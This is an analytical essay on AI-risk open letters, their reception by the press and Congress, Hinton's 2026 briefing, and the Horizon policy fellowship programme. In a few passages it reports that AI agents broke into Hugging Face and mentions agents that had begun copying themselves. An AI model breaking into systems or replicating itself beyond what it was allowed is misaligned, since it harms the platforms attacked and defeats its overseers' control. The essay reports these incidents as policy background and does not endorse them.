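Most legislators cannot judge whether a future AI system might escape human control. They can see from a list of eminent signatories that people who know the field are willing to express this worry publicly, so a politician who mentions it probably won't look foolish. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was open about this aim. In *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), which announced the one-sentence statement, he hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window". The signatures do not show why the signatories are worried, how likely they think the danger is or how long they have studied it.

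Experts can also learn from signatures what their colleagues think. A scientist may keep a worry to herself because she thinks her colleagues would laugh at it, and they may keep quiet for the same reason. A public list can end this silence without giving any of them new evidence about AI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the October 2025 statement, discussed its aim of creating "common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

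To judge expert opinion from a list of signatories, readers need to know how many people had the chance to sign. Three hundred signatures would suggest much broader support if the organisers had asked 400 people than if they had asked 30,000, but the published list would look the same. People are also more likely to sign once others have, so later signatures are weaker evidence than earlier ones.

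The July 2026 letter allows a rough estimate of the share of staff who signed, because all its signatories worked for a few companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces one reader's calculation that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, or about 4% overall. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably included many people who do not build AI. The other 96% may have disagreed, missed the letter or preferred not to sign anything, so the figure is only a minimum for support.

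Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who already knew the arguments, revised his probabilities for several possible futures, largely because of the letter. He became more optimistic that people would handle AI wisely. From the names on the letter, he learned something about how willing staff at rival companies were to cooperate, but little about whether AI is dangerous.

### Why the May 2023 statement was one sentence long

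Each claim added to a public statement gives some experts a reason not to sign it. Suppose a statement makes five claims: that AI could cause human extinction, that the chance is at least 10%, that it could happen within 20 years, that today's methods could lead to it, and that governments should license large training runs. If 80% of experts accept each claim, independently of the others, only about a third accept all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, and in practice fewer experts would drop out, because people who accept one such claim are more likely to accept the rest.

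The Center for AI Safety's statement in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and does not call on anyone in particular to act. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it, and Sam Altman could sign it while building the systems that other signatories wanted him to stop building.

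According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. It explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might help. The organisers had therefore cut almost everything except the word "extinction", which scientists had found embarrassing. This was shrewd, because the news was who was willing to sign a sentence containing that word.

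Reporters wanted to know how AI could kill everyone, and Hendrycks answered in an email to CBS. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) quotes the email, in which he listed "numerous pathways" to disaster, including the use of AI to create bioweapons. Readers then saw his explanation next to hundreds of eminent names, although the signatories had endorsed only the one-sentence statement.

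The July 2026 letter is longer but has the same weakness. Nate Soares of MIRI went through it clause by clause and complained that "emerging risks" was ambiguous. He suspected that ordinary readers would think of recent break-ins by AI agents, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because he thought a more explicit letter would have lost signatories. The signatories' comments support him. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping, while a colleague wanted preparations that would make even an indefinite ban possible.

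Hayek thought vagueness helped an idea spread among people who knew little about it. In these letters, vagueness also helped specialists who disagreed with each other sign the same text.

### What newspapers and officials did next

Many news outlets reported the July letter accurately. Reuters, Bloomberg, NBC and Politico ran headlines about managing or pacing AI, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. But CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, when they had only asked for the means to do so later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

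The letters' effect on policy is harder to determine. An official who quotes a statement has noticed it, but may already have held the same view. If an official acts after a statement appears but doesn't quote it, the timing is almost no evidence of influence, because so much else was happening in AI at the same time.

The extinction statement was quoted most clearly in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The statement had evidently made extinction risk from AI a respectable enough subject for such a speech. The Commission had already proposed the EU's main AI law in 2021, so the statement cannot have prompted it.

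The American record for 2023 contains little evidence that the statement caused the Senate activity that followed it. That summer, the Senate's AI Working Group held three educational briefings on AI for senators, then the first classified briefing for all senators on AI alone. The statement may have helped prompt these briefings, but ChatGPT had already been out for half a year when the statement appeared. Hinton had also said in early May, before the statement, that he would share his views with Senator Bernie Sanders and the White House (Fortune, 2023).

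Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026, five days before the employees' letter, so the letter could not have prompted it. The bill would let the government order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed down or stopped. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

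There is better evidence that the employees' letter influenced how politicians talked. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws jointly wrote a letter urging the companies to work together "to pace the frontier of AI development" (published by the New York State Assembly, 2026). They probably got that phrase from the employees' letter, directly or through the press, but they went further than the employees by wanting the companies to coordinate immediately.

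That month, more than 100 Democrats asked the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the election recess until Congress had passed safeguards. According to Common Dreams, they wrote that "AI experts and leading companies agree" that safeguards and American leadership are compatible. They cited expert agreement as the organisers of open letters hope politicians will, but didn't name a letter. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, appealed to recent admissions by the companies' chief executives, CNBC reported in *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026).

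Johnson refused and said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reported that Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". The warnings gave politicians who wanted rules useful quotations, but there is little sign that they persuaded leaders who did not want rules. Politicians also had other evidence. A senator's 2026 floor speech, archived on GovInfo, cited METR's measurements of how fast AI was improving and figures for the companies' spending on data centres.

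### Hinton's briefing of Congress

On 16 September 2026, Hinton privately briefed members of Congress at the Capitol. Fourlis (2026) noted in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost Greece, that there was no transcript or sworn testimony. Outsiders know about the briefing mainly from what people told reporters afterwards.

Sanders organised the briefing, and his letter inviting other senators is unusually direct evidence of why. Axios reported that he cited the post in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and explained why he was leaving, and that he wrote of discussing a "recent incident" and the dangers of AI. Coxon had been one of more than a thousand people who signed the employees' letter in July.

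Hinton's fame surely helped him get a hearing, but his signatures probably do not explain the invitation. He and Sanders had already appeared together at Georgetown University in November 2025 to discuss AI, as Combs (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*. The organisers of open letters also had a more direct route to Congress, since Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was also invited to speak. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, was invited too.

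When reporters asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report based largely on NBC's, has the fullest account of the audience. Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that people had only the last few minutes left to meaningfully control agents that had begun to copy themselves. Hinton's reported remarks were about AI improving AI, not copying itself. Warren may have heard the claim about copying from another speaker, or Hinton's point may have changed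 in the retelling.

The only Republican there, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously. By that standard, he only had to think it unreasonable to put the chance below 1%, whether or not Hinton's conclusion was right. A famous scientist's warning can convince someone who cannot follow the technical argument that a lower estimate would be unreasonable.

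Kennedy also tried to speed his own kill-switch bill through the Senate, but Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. Senior senators from both parties had reopened talks on older proposals, a move SBS attributed to concern about the Hugging Face incident. The House went into recess without passing any AI law, and Lieu and Moran's bill was still in committee in late November. The briefing gave some legislators vivid things to say, but no report shows that it changed a vote.

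### Objections to the letters

Critics object that knowledge of neural networks does not make someone an authority on policy. The Center for AI Safety had a partial answer in 2023, because its signatories included specialists in pandemics and nuclear science as well as AI. But comparing AI with those dangers requires knowledge of both, and each group of specialists knew mainly its own field. The employees who signed in 2026 were better qualified to describe the pressure on their companies, but they had no special knowledge of how to negotiate an international agreement. The first day's list also included a recruiter and an account executive, and the total counted their signatures equally with a chief scientist's.

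Expertise matters less when a letter's demand is openly political. The October 2025 signatories wanted any superintelligence to have "strong public buy-in", and an actor or a former president can speak about that as well as a computer scientist. The signatures of both Bannon and Rice show politicians in either party that they would not be alone in supporting the demand, but add no evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

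A second complaint is that company leaders are self-interested. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman has said OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A company that fears losing ground would like the government to hold back its rivals too, and describing its products as dangerously powerful can also advertise them. Defenders can reply that businesses rarely invite regulation, and that nearly a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some expected signing to harm them.

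Both sides have a point, because a sincerely worried company and a calculating one could both support rules that bind every firm. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting a disadvantage its rivals don't share, and Altman said OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. A financial interest does not make a person's claim false, and it is not enough to predict what they will support. Common Dreams reported that Representative Ro Khanna favoured blocking superintelligence until stronger safeguards exist, although his wife held millions of dollars in AI shares.

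Organisers also choose whom to approach. Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the Center for AI Safety released its statement after persuading major industry figures to sign, and Mowshowitz thought the people behind the July letter had concentrated on senior staff. A list of genuine supporters can therefore misrepresent what a profession thinks. Organisers could correct much of this problem by publishing how many people they asked and how many refused. The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to what researchers think, despite their low response rates, because researchers were invited without regard to their views.

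### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The most widely shared criticism is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made it within days of the pause letter, which had cited their research on the dangers of language models. They thought the letter's speculation about digital minds distracted people from exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies.

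In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

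This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that one fear pushes out another. But reading a few headlines is brief compared with years of coverage, and people can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can deal with two bills. The experiments also did not measure what journalists cover, what funders pay for or what legislators have time for, which often concern critics more.

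The little evidence about legislators does not support the critics either. In the week of Hinton's briefing, the House planned to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres, according to WVIA's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). So the issue nearest to a vote was one that already affected voters. Sanders had warned for years about lost jobs, harm to children and the power of a few rich men, and he continued to do so after he began warning about superintelligence.

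Employees have also campaigned on nearer dangers. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute involved domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction warnings, and critics could reasonably argue that present harms would have received even more attention.

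### Sources, dealers or both

A signatory can be a source for one part of a letter and what Hayek called a second-hand dealer in ideas for another. Pachocki sees OpenAI's internal results, so he is a source when he signs a statement about how close the companies are to automating AI research. He is much closer to a second-hand dealer when he signs a request for international governance. Hayek's term hardly applies to the researchers who asked for more research in 2015, because they were speaking almost entirely about their own field.

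The public figures of 2025 had large audiences and mostly no training in AI, and some of them plainly judged AI safety by how well it suited their other views. At a Future of Life Institute event the day before Hinton's briefing, Bannon said "We're not doomers" and supported curbs on AI as part of a nationalist programme that included expelling Chinese researchers from American laboratories. Sanders, who spoke just before him, presented AI as another case of the rich deciding for everyone else.

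At the Capitol, Hinton spoke from his own expertise and relayed other people's views within a few minutes. He has first-hand knowledge of how neural networks learn, but he had left Google more than three years earlier. When he told reporters that superintelligence might be close, he relied on other people's forecasts, saying "a lot of the researchers are saying only a few years". The forecasts he chose were much shorter than the typical answer that AI Impacts had collected in December 2024. Opinion may well have moved since then, but his audience had no way to check.

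## The Horizon fellowships for policy staff

Few legislative aides could have checked Hinton's forecast either. Travis Moore, who worked for a Democratic House member for six years, felt "increasingly underwater" as technology questions came up and found experts hard to reach, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes hearing from congressional staff whose only instruction is that their boss wants to do something on AI.

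In 2022, Open Philanthropy began paying to put people who knew about AI or biotechnology into such offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, now runs the programme. It is the best-known and most criticised policy fellowship with roots in the AI safety movement.

### How the fellowship works

Open Philanthropy first advertised the programme in 2021, under its own name. It wrote in its call for applicants that US policy would shape AI and biotechnology, and that it wanted to help people interested in its priority areas try policy work. It expected most fellows to have no policy experience.

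Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project. He had helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, where he found that hiring technical experts who had never worked in policy was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot had no organisation of his own at first, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship for one cycle, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon then took over the fellowship as an independent non-profit.

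Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists four steps.

1. **Selection.** Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and complete a short paid work test. They usually need some expertise in their technology, which can come from private study.
2. **Training.** From January to March, fellows learn remotely and part-time how the federal government works and how to write memos. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in policy. For most of the first cohort, the remote part took about seven hours a week for eight weeks.
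3. **Matching.** Fellows decide which offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, and the host decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.
4. **Placement.** Fellows work full-time for 12 months, or six if they are junior, and may get a second term. Horizon pays them, while the host supervises and directs their work.

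Junior fellows, who can only go to think tanks, earn a base salary of $78,000. The base is $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

Horizon says it has more than 100 current and former fellows, and that over 90% of former fellows moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Host organizations often hire their fellows. For example, a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee later joined its staff.

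### Who pays

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, brought Horizon to wide attention. It reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies. This suits offices with small budgets, because they get a full-time expert for free.

Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first class of fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy was always meant to become one funder among several, and the magazine also listed the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as supporters. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz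 and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit. Even with other donors, Horizon could hardly have grown as it did without the couple's money.

Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes in return. This rule would exclude a donor who wanted fellows to promote a particular bill, but not one who expected better policy if more people in government had thought about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had expressed roughly that expectation in 2021.

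### What Politico found in 2023

Politico reported that more than a dozen AI fellows on Horizon salaries were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

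Politico asked the offices what the fellows did.

| Office | Fellow's subject | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan |
| Senator Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Senator Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Senator Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow had limited involvement in AI policy |
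| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research |

These offices had an obvious reason to play down the work of someone employed by an outside group. Still, Politico had little evidence for its claim that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. It cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's tasks. The same words appear in the 2021 call for applicants, a job description written before any fellow had started work. Politico also had photographs of two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. The photographs show only that the fellows attended, which is normal for a senator's aides.

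Politico's investigation was stronger on how the programme chose fellows. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which described the programme as open to people who shared the funder's concern with "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's own page no longer contained this language.

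Both statements may be true, because a programme can select for interest in a subject without asking what applicants believe about it. But people interested in AI catastrophe are more likely than others to think it plausible, so such a programme could still end up with fellows unusually worried about AI. Where a programme advertises also affects who applies. As late as 2025, effective altruism's website carried a notice for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which it filed under AI safety and policy.

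Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that even in the first year the organisation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Zwetsloot also said he had run the project independently. The 2021 call gave a different impression. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote of reviewing applications with outside advisers, and required its own agreement before a fellow could stay for a second term. Zwetsloot may have done all this as its consultant, but applicants knew that the programme was Open Philanthropy's.

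### The charge of a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. He described the fellowships as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had set up at arm's length to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

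Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies. It had made a grant to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the programme officer who had studied how new fields grow, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz said any profit from his Anthropic shares would go to his philanthropy, and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

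Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that fellows held a range of views and that Horizon did not direct them to particular offices. The matching process supports the last claim, because a fellow needs an offer from the host.

Stretton's description of the fellows as the industry's staffers was inaccurate. A philanthropist who holds shares in one AI company is not the industry, and Moskovitz's promise to give away the profits further weakens the financial motive. But the promise doesn't address the other part of the complaint, that a funder with strong opinions on AI was paying the people who advised senators on AI, since a funder's convictions can distort advice as much as greed can.

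Stretton's rule, applied strictly, would bar almost any outside body from paying for AI expertise in Congress, because few donors would pay for it unless they cared about AI policy. Requiring disclosure would be much less restrictive. If every memo and meeting request named the fellow's funder, a senator or a lobbyist on the other side could discount the advice accordingly. Horizon lists its fellows on its website, but a legislator reading a colleague's amendment has no reason to look there.

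Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench a few large companies because only they could cope with it. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt. Much depends on where a bill's drafters set the threshold for needing a licence. To take invented figures, a $5 million licence would cost a company with $5 billion in revenue 0.1% of it and a company with $10 million half, so a broad rule would favour large companies, as Raji said. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare the small company until it wanted to compete at the frontier.

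### Briefing congressional staff in 2023

Advocates also approached staff who already worked in Congress. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the think tank RAND, wrote a detailed proposal for licensing that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. On 19 April he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet.

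Politico obtained the email, and a RAND spokesman confirmed its contents. He said Alstott had wanted to keep the proposal private because it was not yet final. That is a weak excuse, since the proposal had already gone to 40 people who write laws. Open Philanthropy had granted RAND $5.5 million the same month for research on risks from advanced AI, and gave another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND said funders could not influence its conclusions.

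In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework, and Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott's proposal may have contributed to the framework, but the timing is weak evidence of that, because Sam Altman had also urged Congress to license AI companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark came out against licensing in June. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

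Another advocate, Akash Wasil, described doing this kind of work in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. He held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June of that year and found them willing to listen. As with Gates's interviews, the people he met had agreed to a meeting, and he was the one who judged how the meetings went.

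Not everyone in Washington warmed to AI safety. Officials were used to practical disputes about racial profiling, disinformation or copyright. The economist Robin Hanson, once an effective altruist, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that effective altruists "stand out as talking about a whole different topic, in a whole different style". A fellow who has spent a year answering an office's letters about broadband can raise the same topic in a style colleagues recognise, which may be the main advantage of a placement over a briefing.

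### Criticism in 2025 and 2026

Critics in 2023 mostly thought Horizon's backers were drawing attention away from present harms and towards rules that suited big AI companies. By 2025 conservatives were attacking Horizon too, but over different policies.

The Washington Examiner focused on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon said in its profiles that one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls", and that another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Banks's office had also worked with Elizabeth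 Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China while the fellow was there.

Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Many Republicans who had never met a Horizon fellow also wanted to keep chips from China, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without the fellow. The bill only partly fits the 2023 charge of serving industry. It would have cost Nvidia sales abroad, but American AI companies would have been able to buy the chips first.

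The fellows did not all agree with their funders. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' views on export controls and effective altruism varied widely, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. This split shows that Horizon was not working for one party, but it is little evidence about the fellows' views on AI risk, because those views do not divide neatly by party.

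In 2026 Trump's officials turned on effective altruism as a whole. Nolan and Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reported that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" that September. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations pushing for tougher rules, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Two months before the department's post, Horizon had been telling applicants that its former fellows worked at the department. If officials start to treat a Horizon fellowship as a sign of belonging to a hostile movement, the programme's original funding could become its fellows' biggest handicap.

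### Other fellowships

Congress had outside-funded fellows before Horizon. Moore founded TechCongress, now in its eleventh year, after leaving his job in the House. He modelled it on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings health professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in Congress, and 16 more started in 2026, in the offices of both parties. Roll Call described two fellows. Victoria Houed had hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the House Speaker, where she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander worked for the Senate Small Business Committee on renewing a programme that helps small companies commercialise science.

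The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a special group of AAAS fellows working on AI in Senate offices. Stretton's complaint about the AI industry applies much better to these fellowships than to Horizon, because the companies were helping to pay for advice on laws that would bind them. The AAAS, a long-established scientific society, was an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, but Horizon is also an intermediary between Moskovitz and its fellows.

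Horizon differs from both in its origin. A former congressional aide started TechCongress because offices lacked technical help in general. Horizon grew out of a grantmaker's plan to manage the long-term effects of a few technologies, and it still concentrates on AI and biotechnology.

The Horizon fellowship also covers more of the policy world than TechCongress, which places people only in Congress. A Horizon fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in a Senate office. Open Philanthropy was also funding several of the think tanks that host fellows, on a much larger scale, including $97 million to CSET in two grants, in 2019 and 2021. So the same donors could pay for a proposal at a think tank, for the fellow who helped to write it and for the Senate aide who received it. The think tank, the fellow and the aide might each be acting independently and in good faith, but a senator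 who heard the same idea from all three would probably overestimate how many separate judgements lay behind it.

Critics and supporters agree that Congress accepts such help because it lacks enough technical expertise of its own. In 1972 it gained the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. Republicans abolished the office in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. A science team at the Government Accountability Office has taken over part of its work and now has more than 100 staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers privately funded fellowships broadly good, but in comments to Transformer he questioned why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself. Zwetsloot has said he hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary.

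Without the fellows, companies would fill more of the gap, and a legislator who lost a fellow might hear more from Meta. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. An ordinary fellow's salary and stipends come to about $150,000 a year, so Meta's lobbying budget would pay for roughly 170 fellows for a year, not counting Horizon's own costs.

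### What a staff member can change

Congressional fellows research policy, prepare members for hearings, explain technology to colleagues, draft bills and look for allies. In most of this work they choose what the legislator sees. An aide who summarises ten reports in two pages decides which reports get little mention, and an aide who suggests witnesses for a hearing influences which experts the whole committee hears.

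Staff have the most freedom when the legislator has no firm view. The staff who called Hammond had bosses who wanted to do "something on AI", and could have steered those bosses towards deepfakes, job losses or the loss of control over advanced systems. Blumenthal's aides had less freedom on licensing once he had announced his plan, but somebody still had to define which systems needed a licence. Hayek thought such details often determine what a policy achieves.

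Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior congressional aides and found that they systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged them more, and aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. The study was not about AI or fellows, but fellows could easily make both errors. A fellow whose friends and former colleagues all worry about superintelligence may overestimate how much voters worry about it, and one from an AI company may underestimate it.

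A newcomer's influence is limited, however. Houed found that seniority, committee seats and party leadership mattered more in Congress than good ideas. In Schneider's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, a conversation with Zwetsloot and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, Garg said it takes time to learn skills such as getting a provision into the annual defence bill. The discussion treated patience and coalition-building as more useful than technical brilliance. If that is right, a fellow will probably achieve much less in the first year than as a permanent staff member in the fifth.

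### Evidence of effect

Horizon's figures on later careers are the best evidence that the programme has a lasting effect. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The evaluators interviewed several fellows, who all said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. The evaluators thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, but still recommended Horizon to donors.

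People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so some would have done so anyway. If 90% of fellows stay in the field, and 70% of equally good applicants whom Horizon turned down also find policy jobs, then Horizon changed the careers of about one fellow in five. The 70% is invented, because Horizon has not published what happened to the people it rejected. TechCongress reports that two-thirds of its graduates moved into public service or non-profits, but it recruits technologists from other careers and counts different jobs, so its figure is not comparable with the 90% for Horizon.

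The evidence about the fellows' effect on policy consists of examples. Zwetsloot's highlight from the first year was a fellow who helped run the government's free Covid test and mask programme, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. This work was clearly useful but had nothing to do with AI. In the export-control cases, fellows worked on a policy that many effective altruists favour, but each office was already responsible for the subject or interested in it.

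Offices that care about AI are more likely to want an AI fellow, so simply comparing offices with and without fellows would exaggerate the fellows' influence. Heinrich, Rounds and Young would probably have asked more questions about AI than other senators even without Horizon.

RAND hosts Horizon fellows but also makes its own case to government. Jason Matheny, its chief executive and a former member of Horizon's advisory board, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action that he expected the White House to take the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Matheny was in a position to know what RAND had sent to the White House, but he was speaking to his own staff and had an incentive to overstate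 RAND's influence.

A sound test of whether fellows influence their offices would assign them partly by chance. Offices want more fellows than are available. In 2019, for example, 100 offices were interested in AAAS's 30 congressional fellows. When a fellow has offers from two offices and likes them equally, a coin toss could decide between them. Researchers would then compare the bills the two offices introduced, the witnesses they proposed and the questions they asked at hearings over the next two years. The people classifying this material should not know which office had the fellow.

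The dispute about Horizon is over whether its fellows push offices to focus on catastrophic risk more than other technologists would. A study should therefore pair each office that has a Horizon fellow with one that has a TechCongress or AAAS fellow. If both kinds of fellow led to the same mix of questions and bills, the critics' main fear would be mistaken. Pairing Horizon offices with offices that have no fellow would instead measure the effect of having a fellow at all.

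The small number of fellows makes their effect on congressional offices hard to measure. With 15 offices in each group, and 20% of the comparison offices raising catastrophic risk in hearings, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if Horizon's fellows raised the share to about 70%. To detect a smaller effect, they would have to combine many years of placements. Much of an aide's influence also leaves no public trace, as when one persuades a senator to drop a clause before anyone else has read it. The effect on fellows' careers would be easier to study. Horizon could choose at random among the finalists it finds hardest to rank, then track both those it selected and those it turned down.

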